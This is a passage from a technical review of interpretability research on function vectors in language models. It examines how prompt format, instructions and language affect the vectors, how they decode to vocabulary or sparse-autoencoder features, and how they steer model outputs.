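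The choice of heads also affects how to interpret a function vector that fails. If the vector built from the top AIE heads has no effect on a task, other heads may still carry enough information to trigger the task, as the mean-field heads do for French in Gemma-2.

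## What in the prompt shapes the vector

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt but keeps what all the prompts share. Todd and colleagues' prompts all use the labels "Q:" and "A:", leave the answer open and convey the task through examples. The antonym vector might therefore represent "give the opposite", or something narrower like "give the opposite as an English word after a colon". Later researchers tested this by building vectors from single prompts, from prompts in other formats and from written instructions.

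### How single examples add up

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* builds a separate vector $v(p)$ from each prompt $p$, without averaging. It tests six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on prompts with three, five or ten examples.

To isolate the contribution of example $i$, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples, so that it could draw only on example $i$ and the query. The selected heads' summed output under this restriction is the sub-vector $s_i(p)$. They then looked for coefficients $c_i$ such that

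$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, s_i(p)$$

The coefficients depend on an example's position but not on the prompt, so the same five coefficients have to work for every five-example prompt in a batch.

In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the reconstructed vectors were close to the real ones on all ten tasks, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). The reconstruction accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. When inserted into zero-shot prompts, the reconstructed vectors recovered at least 97% of the accuracy of the real ones, according to the slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*.

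Some of this additivity follows from how attention works, since a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If blocking the other examples only rescaled the remaining attention weights, and the query received little attention, a single head's full output would be an average of its outputs for the separate examples, weighted by its attention to each. But attention differs between heads and between prompts, and blocking examples also changes the last token's state in early layers, which affects where later heads attend. So it was not obvious in advance that one set of coefficients would work for all heads and prompts.

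The researchers ran two controls. When they scrambled the directions of the sub-vectors but kept their lengths and the angles between them, the fit fell to about zero. When they used sub-vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity often stayed between 0.80 and 0.85, and the variance explained between 70% and 80%. They stress that these values are well below the real fit, but they are still quite high, which suggests that much of a prompt's vector stays the same whichever examples the prompt contains. This supports averaging vectors across prompts, although the shared part may include constant output from the heads that is unrelated to the task.

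The fit seems to get worse in longer prompts. In a preliminary check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the variance explained ranged from 69% to 90% and was below 87.5% in seven of eight cases. The reconstructed vectors achieved 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy.

### What examples gain from context

A model normally uses the earlier examples when it processes each new one. To find out what this contributes, the researchers block attention between examples, so that the model processes each one separately. They also block attention between the examples and the query, but let the last token attend to everything.

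On ordinary tasks, context mainly evens out the selected heads' attention across the examples. When the model processes the examples separately, these heads attend more to the later ones. For country capitals with ten examples, the average position of their attention is 5.98 without context and 5.44 with it, where 5.5 is the middle.

Context matters more when some examples fit several tasks. The pair "let → let" could illustrate the past tense or copying, while "make → made" rules out copying. The researchers wrote prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. When the model processed the examples in ten-example past-tense prompts separately, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the heads' attention, roughly their share by number. With context, they received 61%.

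The coefficients $c_i$ shift in the same way. The table gives them for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on prompts with five examples. In the ambiguous prompts, only examples 2 and 4 rule out copying.

| Task | How the model processes the examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Separately | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital | In context | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
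| Past tense, ambiguous | Separately | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | In context | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the ambiguous prompts, the fifth example has the largest coefficient when processed alone but a coefficient near zero in context. The in-context coefficients may not measure each example's separate contribution, because the model's representation of an example in context can also include information from earlier examples.

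Context could improve a function vector by changing where the heads attend or what they take from those positions. A head's attention to a position depends on how well a vector at the last token matches the key vector at that position. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from the position. Because these parts of the computation are separate, the researchers could combine the matching from a normal run with the values from a run with separate examples, or the reverse.

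Let $F(m, c)$ be the accuracy after inserting the resulting function vector, where $m$ is 1 if the matching comes from the normal run and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the same for the values. The contribution of matching is its average effect under both kinds of values:

$$\phi_{\text{match}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

On ambiguous tasks, matching contributed at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt layout. The values contributed that much in 56 combinations, and matching did too in all but three of these. On ordinary tasks, neither contribution reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Context thus helps mainly by directing attention to the informative examples, and it helps most when other examples are uninformative.

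The researchers also tested what determines this attention. In many theoretical models of in-context learning, attention goes to examples whose inputs resemble the query. To test this, they replaced the last token's matching vector with one from a prompt that had either unrelated examples or a different query word, and left the rest of the original prompt unchanged. In one ambiguous task, the resulting function vector's accuracy fell from 52% to 39% with a different query word, and to 19% with unrelated examples. The examples had more influence than the query in most ambiguous tasks, with capitalising words as the main exception.

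The choice of examples probably has little effect on the averaged vector when each example shows the task clearly, but it could matter much more if many of them also fit a simpler task.

### Different labels and separators

Todd and colleagues tested the influence of format by extracting GPT-J's function vectors from the original "Q:" and "A:" prompts and inserting them into prompts with 20 other templates. These templates vary the labels before each input and output and the separators between them.

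| Prompts | Without the vector | With the vector | With the vector, original template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.2% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 32.3% | 76.2% | 90.8% |

These are averages over the six main tasks, and the first two columns also average over the 20 templates. Todd and colleagues call the results similar to those with the original template, which slightly overstates the similarity, since accuracy on zero-shot prompts drops by more than 17 points. The accuracies with the vector also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 17 and 14 points.

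With the new templates, the next token still begins a freely chosen answer in the same language as before. The vector could therefore contain a good deal of information about what an answer should look like, and this test would not reveal it.

### A different question type

*Causality ≠ Invariance* describes a larger change of format. The researchers used seven concepts:

- antonyms
- synonyms
- translation
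- past tenses
- plurals
- the category a thing belongs to
- the effect of a cause

They wrote prompts for each concept in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. A multiple-choice antonym prompt, for example, gives the word "spherical" with the options "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy", and the correct answer is the letter for "flat". They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, and ran them through Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

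Each prompt's vector was the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest AIE (five heads in the larger Llama model). In that model, vectors from prompts with the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept had a cosine similarity near zero. The vectors still grouped by question type when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word instead of the letter, so the difference does not come from answering with letters.

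The researchers conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". The cosine similarities alone don't establish this. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a concept part at right angles, and the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Two prompts in the same format but with unrelated concepts would then have a cosine similarity of 0.90, while two with the same concept but unrelated formats would have a similarity of only 0.10, even if their concept parts were identical. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would show whether the vectors share such a concept part.

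Some evidence suggests that they do. In the test of patching between formats described earlier, averages from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer on open-ended English prompts by up to 0.23, and averages from French or Spanish prompts raised it by up to 0.41, though part of these gains could come from removing the head's original output. Averages from open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer on multiple-choice prompts by at most 0.02.

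#### Heads that group prompts by concept

To look for a representation that depends less on format, the researchers used the ranking by consistency mentioned in the previous section, which comes from representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They took one head's output on every prompt and computed the cosine similarity $S_{pq}$ for every pair of prompts $p$ and $q$, about 550,000 pairs in all. They set $C_{pq}$ to 1 if the two prompts show the same concept and to 0 if not, whatever their formats. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two sets of numbers:

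$$\text{score} = \rho\,(S_{pq},\, C_{pq})$$

A head scores high if its outputs are more similar for two antonym prompts in different formats than for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt in the same format. The score doesn't depend on whether the head affects the answer. The researchers call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

This ranking and the AIE ranking share few of their top $K$ heads, as the table shows. The last column gives the overlap expected by chance at $K = 100$.

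| Model | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | Expected by chance at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The two rankings are somewhat related, since their overlap at $K = 100$ is at least about three times the chance level in every model. But a vector made from the top five or ten heads of one ranking includes almost nothing from the top heads of the other.

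#### Steering with "salty"

The researchers compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt contains three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, and two English-to-French translations, followed by an English query word. For the query "salty", the larger Llama model normally has a 49% probability of starting the French translation and a 2% probability of answering "sweet". The researchers then multiplied an antonym vector by 10 and added it at the last token. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

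| Vector | Format of the prompts it came from | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Open-ended, English | sweet (+56), fresh (+16), bland (+6) |
| Function vector | Open-ended, French | su (+31), dou (+27), frais (+5) |
| Function vector | Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53), A (+1) |
| Concept vector | Open-ended, English | sweet (+49), fresh (+8), bland (+3) |
| Concept vector | Open-ended, French | sweet (+54), fresh (+9), bland (+3) |
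| Concept vector | Multiple choice | sweet (+35), fresh (+12), bland (+4) |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts thus conveyed the language as well as the right relation. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted the bracket that comes before every answer in those prompts. The concept vector promoted English antonyms in all three cases.

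Concept vectors don't seem to encode a particular language. In a further test, the researchers replaced the English antonyms in the prompt with Spanish ones and the French translations with English ones. A concept vector from English antonym prompts then pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms. The prompt therefore determined the language, while the vector strengthened the antonym relation.

Concept vectors, however, have very little effect on zero-shot prompts, where nothing indicates the task. They can apparently strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, but not introduce one. A function vector extracted from prompts in the same format as the test prompt also generally produces larger gains than a concept vector.

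These results are compatible with the 20 templates. Changing "Q:" to another label doesn't change the type of answer, so a vector that contains both a relation and a type of answer still produces the right word. Changing to multiple choice or to another language changes what should come next, so the same vector pushes the model towards the wrong kind of output. The tests also differ in that Todd and colleagues inserted one vector per task into different prompts, while the "salty" test extracts the vector from different prompts.

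### Translation vectors and other languages

A function vector from English-to-French prompts may contain something closer to "not English" than to French in particular. In the larger models of *Causality ≠ Invariance*, function vectors from Spanish antonym prompts made French answers more likely almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, on test prompts where French was the only foreign language.

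In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish prompts in three multilingual models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They inserted the vectors into zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and measured how far the correct translation in each of ten languages rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

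It moved up in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which none of the vectors came from. Inserting the vectors in the middle layers produced the greatest gains. The average improvement was largest for the languages in other scripts, but their words also started much further down, so they had more room to rise.

The translation vectors for different languages also come mostly from the same heads. When Laiyk and colleagues ranked the heads separately for several translation directions, eight of the top ten were the same for every direction in Gemma 2, seven in Llama 3.2 and six in Tiny Aya. This overlap helps explain why a vector from one direction affects other languages. It doesn't show that the vectors have the same content, since the same heads could produce different outputs for French and German.

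Rank is a weak measure of translation, as Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge. A word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place gains a lot by this measure, but the model will still almost never produce it. Their examples also suggest that one language can dominate. For "password", inserting a translation vector into Llama 3.2 raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations each gained half a point or less. GPT-J's English-to-French vector makes the model produce the correct French word on about 45% of zero-shot queries. A vector with no information about the target language could hardly do that, so translation vectors probably contain a general signal to translate and a weaker one for the language.

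Laiyk and colleagues also tested what happens without the vector's direction. They removed from the residual stream whatever part of it pointed along the function vector:

$$h_\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell - (h_\ell \cdot \hat{v}_t)\,\hat{v}_t$$

where $\hat{v}_t$ is the function vector scaled to length one. Correct translations fell in the ranking, again in several languages. Accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one or two points, so the direction matters more for translation than for the models' general performance.

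### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction instead of examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) built function vectors from short instructions such as "Create an opposing term", each followed by a query. A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each model and task. To rank the heads, they replaced the instruction with unrelated tokens (as Pham and colleagues did), a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

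In the best models, inserting the resulting vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy on 50 tasks from below 20% to above 50%. With the instructions in the prompt, two instruction-tuned Llama models reached 83% and 85%, so the vectors recover much, but not all, of the effect.

Most of the heads behind these vectors differ from those selected using examples. The two methods shared seven of their top 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Unrelated rankings would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is probably not due to chance.

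The difference between the baselines could account for some of the mismatch. Unlike shuffled labels, unrelated tokens don't show what kind of answer to give, so a head that only conveys "answer with a single word" could rank high for instructions and low for examples. The top heads were broadly similar for all three kinds of replacement text, even though one kind, an instruction for another task, indicates that there is a task to perform. This suggests that the choice of baseline is not the main reason for the mismatch, but none of the three closely resembles a shuffled-label prompt.

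#### Which heads are more general

Davidson and colleagues also argue that the heads from instructions are more useful for examples than the heads from examples are for instructions. The table gives the indirect effects they measured for each set of heads in both settings, in percentage points of probability. The brackets compare each result with that of the heads selected for that setting.

| Model | Setting: examples, heads from examples | Setting: examples, heads from instructions | Setting: instructions, heads from instructions | Setting: instructions, heads from examples |
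|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 (21%) | 0.36 | 0.18 (50%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 (16%) | 0.72 | 0.27 (37%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 (23%) | 0.28 | 0.10 (33%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 (25%) | 0.67 | 0.19 (28%) |

In absolute terms, the claim holds in all four models (for example, 0.29 is more than 0.18). But top heads generally have larger effects in the setting with examples. Relative to the best heads for each setting, the order reverses, with the heads from examples keeping 28% to 50% of the possible effect on instructions and the heads from instructions keeping only 16% to 25% on examples. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head has a larger effect with instructions, so the setting with examples does not favour all heads. But the median effect is only about 0.00001 to 0.001 points, and it is weak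 evidence of how large the effects of top heads can be.

They also built mixed vectors, taking the heads from one method (instructions or examples) and the average outputs from the other. All of these worked less well than the ordinary vectors, though the loss was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way around. That fits their claim, but it could also mean that examples make the outputs more effective whichever heads are used.

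#### Adding both vectors

If instructions and examples supply different information, a model should do better with both vectors than with either alone. Models usually did, except for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. In some models this worked about as well as adding two different ones. The advantage of combining different vectors was clearer when they chose the best layer for each model. The vectors may well complement each other, but part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention.

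#### The role of instruction tuning

Vectors from examples work in both base and instruction-tuned models, while vectors from instructions work much better after tuning. OLMo 2, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, includes a released version from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the vectors from instructions improve. They improved after training on model answers and again after training on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

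Davidson and colleagues then took instruction vectors from tuned models and inserted them into the corresponding base models. The smaller Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing, but three other base models came close to the accuracy of their tuned versions with the same vectors. These three could evidently perform the tasks once they had the vector, but they seem to have lacked a reliable way to produce one from an instruction, which tuning probably supplied.

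## What decoding the vector to vocabulary shows

A function vector has as many entries as the state that a model's output layer turns into a prediction, so feeding the vector directly to that layer shows which tokens it favours. When Todd and colleagues did this in GPT-J for 18 tasks, the top tokens for most tasks were the kind of word the task calls for, such as capital cities or plural nouns. A function vector might therefore work simply by making those words more likely, and Todd and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to this possibility.

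### From a vector to a list of tokens

The output layer normally receives the final state at the last token. It normalises that state and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits. Decoding to vocabulary, also called the logit lens, applies the same steps to some other vector $v$, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sets out:

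$$D(v) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,N(v)\big), \qquad N(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - m(v)}{s(v)} + \beta$$

Here $m(v)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $s(v)$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights from training. The softmax turns logits into probabilities.

In normal use, the function vector is added at layer 9, and the later layers process the resulting state before it reaches the output layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that readings from intermediate states can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because the model was never trained to pass those states directly to the output layer. It treats such readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. The warning applies even more to a function vector, which is only part of a state.

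The table lists the five most probable tokens for ten of the tasks.

| Task | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| English to French | a box-drawing character, masc, a Chinese character, embr, a stray byte |
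| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Film review to sentiment | positive and negative (each with and without a space), neutral |
| Athlete to sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis |
| Lower-case the first letter | dr, nr, lc, mc, mr |
| Synonym | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster |

For capital cities, plurals and past tenses, the decoded tokens come from the set of possible answers. Antonyms have no such set, because so many words are the opposite of something, and the antonym vector's tokens mostly suggest opposition or reversal. The capitalising vector decodes to unrelated words that all start with a capital letter.

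The French vector is the clearest exception. Most of its tokens have no obvious connection with French, and the German and Spanish vectors decode to many of the same ones, so the target language can't be identified from the list. However, "Masc" is a dictionary abbreviation for "masculine", the German list includes the stress mark that dictionaries use to show pronunciation, and the synonym list includes "adjective", "noun" and "slang". GPT-J may associate these tasks with dictionary entries, but five tokens per task are too few to be sure.

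How sensible the decoded tokens look is a poor guide to whether a function vector works. The vectors for film reviews and sports decode to the possible answers but have little effect on zero-shot prompts. They may encode those answers but not enough of the rule for choosing between them. The French translation vector decodes to nonsense, but it makes GPT-J translate about 45% of the words correctly.

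### Rebuilding the vector from its tokens

To test whether the decoded words account for the vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same words and inserted those instead. They took the distribution $D(v_t)$, kept the $k$ most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. With $Q_{t,k}$ for the result, they searched for the vector whose own decoding comes closest to it:

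$$\hat{v}_{t,k} = \arg\min_{v}\; \text{CE}\big(Q_{t,k},\, D(v)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions are identical. They did this once with the top 100 tokens and once with all of GPT-J's roughly 50,000. For the full-vocabulary vectors, the last column of the table gives the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

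| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens | Remaining mismatch, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% | 0.0137 |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% | 0.0053 |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% | 0.0019 |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% | 0.0056 |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.0139 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 0.0145 |

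The top 100 tokens are clearly not enough to reproduce the vector's effect. On four of the six tasks, the rebuilt vector scores about 5%, roughly what GPT-J averages on these tasks with no vector. The main exception is capitals, at 58.1%. Conveying the class of answers may account for much of that score, because the query already supplies the country and the capital is often the city most closely associated with it.

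However, the rebuilt vector differs from the original in more than its missing details. Cross-entropy penalises any probability outside the 100 tokens, and the mismatches for the rebuilt vectors are so small (at most 0.0052) that more than 99% of their probability must fall on those tokens. The original vector may spread its probability much more widely. Matching 100 probabilities also leaves most of the vector's 4,096 entries free to vary, and the search could set them to values that are useless or even harmful. The experiment therefore supports Todd and colleagues' conclusion that the top words don't provide enough information to reconstruct a working vector, but it doesn't show that promoting those words contributes nothing.

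#### Why the full match is hard to interpret

Matching all the tokens recovers much more on some tasks. The rebuilt vector keeps 94% of the original accuracy for French, 82% for antonyms and 73% for capitalising, but only about a third for capital cities and past tenses. Todd and colleagues take the remaining gap as further evidence that the vector contains something beyond a set of words to promote. They do not discuss a problem with this inference. The argument below follows from the formula for the output layer and is not a published result.

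An exact match of 50,000 probabilities would determine almost everything about a vector with 4,096 entries, since there are about twelve times as many equations as unknowns. Unless the matrix $W$ has some unusual structure, two vectors with identical decodings must also be identical after normalisation. They can differ only in what normalisation removes. For example, (1, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). Doubling every entry, or adding 5 to every entry, leads to the same result. In general,

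$$D(\hat{v}) = D(v) \quad \text{only if} \quad \hat{v} = a\,v + c\,\mathbf{1}, \quad a > 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Apart from a constant added to every entry, a perfect match fixes the vector's direction and leaves its length open.

The full list of probabilities preserves nearly all the information in the vector's direction, whether or not that information relates to words. This is why a distribution whose top five tokens are nonsense can still yield a good French vector. So even a reconstruction that recovered the full accuracy would not show that the vector works by promoting words.

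The lost accuracy is equally hard to interpret, because a vector's length changes its effect when it is inserted. Adding $2v_t$ at layer 9 is a stronger intervention than adding $v_t$, although the two vectors decode identically. The search doesn't favour the original length, so a rebuilt vector could be too short to have much effect or long enough to disrupt the model. The paper doesn't give the rebuilt vectors' lengths, and the guide to Todd and colleagues' released code doesn't describe the search.

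Small mismatches could also be responsible. The divergence of 0.0137 for antonyms corresponds to a typical logit error of roughly 0.17 when each token is weighted by its probability. Errors on improbable tokens can be much larger because they barely affect the cross-entropy, and later layers might be sensitive to the resulting change in direction.

But the size of the mismatch doesn't predict the loss in accuracy. The vector for capitals has the closest match of all six and loses about two thirds of its accuracy, while the antonym vector has a much worse match and loses less than a fifth. For capitals, matching all the tokens gave lower accuracy than matching 100, though the standard deviations were large, at 15 and 19 points. A difference in length could produce this pattern more easily than small errors in direction. A simple test would be to rescale each rebuilt vector to the length of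 the original and insert it again.

### Which words gain probability after insertion

Todd and colleagues' other experiment avoids these problems by examining the model's actual output. It is the measurement in which the capital-city vector promoted several cities in South Africa and in Syria. The change for a token $w$ is

$$\Delta(w) = \log f(p \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t)[w] - \log f(p)[w]$$

They then compared the tokens that gained the most with the tokens the vector itself decodes to. In the table, city names stand for their first tokens.

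| Vector and query | Largest gains | Change for tokens decoded from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, South Africa | Pretoria +4.7, Johannesburg +4.2, Durban +4.0, Cape Town +3.9, Kimberley +3.7 | London +1.3, Moscow +1.1, Paris +1.0 |
| Capital, Syria | Damascus +4.9, Tartus +4.2, Raqqa +4.1 | London +2.2, Moscow +2.1, Paris +2.1 |
| Antonym, static | evolving +4.0, flexible +3.8, dynamic +3.7 | counterpart +0.4, lesser −0.3 |
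| French, wolf | lou +6.3, ours +6.2, chau +5.8 | embr +2.4, masc −0.6, box-drawing character −1.4 |

If the logarithms are natural, Pretoria becomes about 110 times as likely and London less than four times as likely. GPT-J receives the same vector for South Africa and for Syria, so the difference between the two lists must come from how later layers combine the vector with the query. A vector that only promoted its own decoded words would favour Moscow and Bangkok for every country.

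The comparison somewhat favours the words on the left, because they were selected as the largest gains among some 50,000 tokens, whereas the decoding fixed the words on the right in advance. But selection alone can't explain why the five largest gains for South Africa are all for South African cities. These are only a few examples, but they fit with two other findings. Function vectors work on cyclic tasks, such as naming the next day of the week, and they lose their effect in late layers.

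London, Moscow and Paris become somewhat more likely for both countries. Part of the inserted vector may remain in the residual stream until the end and promote capitals in general, or later layers may promote them in response to the vector. Either way, the decoded words could reflect a real but minor part of the vector's effect.

### Decoding vectors in newer models

In GPT-J, most function vectors decode to the right kind of word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that this happens much less in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf decoded vectors for 12 tasks, each with eight prompt templates, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens matched a correct answer to any item in the task. The average share was between 0.3% and 3.5%, depending on the model, or fewer than two tokens out of 50.

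The vectors for past tenses, plurals and translation into Spanish decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "oman", even though they steered a model with more than 90% accuracy. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception. In the base Llama model, about 82% of that vector's top tokens were single characters, though not the correct letters.

Nadaf presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two partly conflict, since the past-tense and plural vectors in GPT-J do decode to past tenses and plurals. The two studies used different kinds of vector. Nadaf took the average residual stream state on prompts with examples and subtracted the average state on zero-shot prompts, without selecting any heads. These vectors often worked best in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

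The GPT-J vectors, by contrast, include the output of head 24-6, close to the end of the model. That head might supply many of the recognisable words, and decoding each head's average separately would show whether it does. Nadaf's count is also strict, because it treats any past-tense verb outside the task's 90 answers as a miss, but that can't explain "deo".

#### Trained decoders

A tuned lens is meant to correct for differences between layers. The original version, as *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, applies a learned transformation $Ah + b$ to map each layer's states to the final layer before decoding them. Nadaf used a simpler version that rescales and shifts each entry of the state separately. It raised the average share of correct tokens in the decoded vectors only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

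The failure of such a restricted lens seems to be weaker evidence than the failure of a more flexible one, because a decoder that can make fewer transformations is more likely to miss information that is there. Nadaf argues that it is stronger evidence.

The study's main claim is that a vector can steer a model to answers that can't be decoded with the logit lens at any layer. To support this, Nadaf separately decoded the model's states on zero-shot prompts with no vector inserted. For capitals in the base Llama model, inserting the vector gave 88% accuracy. Without it, the right token was among the top ten decoded tokens at most 5.6% of the time, a maximum reached in the last layer.

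That figure is suspicious because decoding the last layer gives the model's own prediction. One of the templates is "The capital of {X} is", which Llama 3.1 should complete correctly for most countries without help. The measure may have missed correct answers, perhaps because the target was "Paris" without the space that normally precedes it. The two scores also use different criteria, since the steering score counts the answer anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score covers only the next token.

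Another of Nadaf's tests shows that the lens missed some information. A small neural network, trained to predict answers from the zero-shot states, put the right capital in its top ten for 39.6% of countries not in its training data. A control network trained on shuffled answers did so for 12.5%. Across all the tasks and models, the network found the answer in five of the ten cases where steering had worked but the logit lens had failed. None of this affects the finding about the vectors' own decodings, except that the same matching problem could have lowered the count of correct tokens.

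### Decoding into features instead of words

Single tokens may not be a good way to describe a function such as "give the opposite". A sparse autoencoder offers an alternative. It is a network that learns to rewrite a model's states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i \theta_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with most } \theta_i = 0$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features, and researchers interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

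Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this mainly to Gemma 1, a 2-billion-parameter model. They used prompts of the form "hot → cold" and averaged the whole residual stream at the arrows to get their vectors. The autoencoder broke each vector into more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vectors had noticeably less effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the averaging, since an autoencoder learns from individual states, which look different from an average of many.

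They therefore adjusted the weights $\theta$ to make the rebuilt vector work. Starting from the autoencoder's weights, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how poorly the model predicts the right answers on zero-shot prompts after Kharlapenko and colleagues insert the rebuilt vector. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. In Gemma 1, this removed about 70% of the active features while keeping or improving the vector's effect. Todd and colleagues also searched for a replacement vector and inserted it, but they optimised theirs to match the decoded words, while Kharlapenko and colleagues optimised for the effect on the task.

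Some of the remaining features are easy to interpret. The antonym feature activates in ordinary text just before the second word of a pair of opposites, for example on "and" in "hot and cold", so "an opposite comes next" describes it better than any list of words. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the activation of such features falls on the arrows, where the model is about to give an answer.

The result also bears on Todd and colleagues' suggestion that models use similar task representations when predicting ordinary text. At least in Gemma 1, part of the antonym vector is active when the model reads a sentence containing a pair of opposites.

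When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted single features, most helped with exactly one task. Translation tasks were an exception because they shared a general feature. The model apparently needs another feature to specify the language. This agrees with Laiyk and colleagues' evidence that translation vectors contain a general signal to translate.

The search adjusts the weights to improve performance, so it finds a small set of features that is sufficient to trigger the task. Other sets might work too, so the features it finds are not necessarily a faithful list of the original vector's contents.

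*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tests whether the same features recur across four tasks that depend on information in the prompt, using three kinds of autoencoder. Several features were selected for more than one task, although with one kind of autoencoder no two tasks shared more than 13% of their combined features. None of the features selected for these four tasks was also selected for facts about which country a city belongs to.

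The absence of shared features is only weak evidence that a model represents a task separately from the facts needed to perform it, because small sets of features drawn at random from a large dictionary would rarely overlap anyway. If the two are separate, a vector for capitals could trigger the recall of a capital without containing the names of any.

Neither study decomposed a sum of selected heads' outputs. Kharlapenko and colleagues' vectors include everything in the residual stream at the arrow token, so some of the features they found may come from MLP layers or from heads that a function vector leaves out.

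## What the vector sets off in later layers

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector activates components in the middle layers that perform the task, rather than performing it itself. A simpler explanation would be that the vector is an offset that turns a query word directly into its answer. Such offsets exist in word embeddings, the fixed word vectors of older language models, where adding the difference between "Warsaw" and "Poland" to the vector for "China" gives something close to "Beijing". The vectors rebuilt from decoded tokens are only weak evidence against this explanation, so the paper's conclusion depends mainly on cyclic tasks and on the layers at which inserting the vector works.

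### Tasks that run in a circle

The argument from antonyms has four premises:

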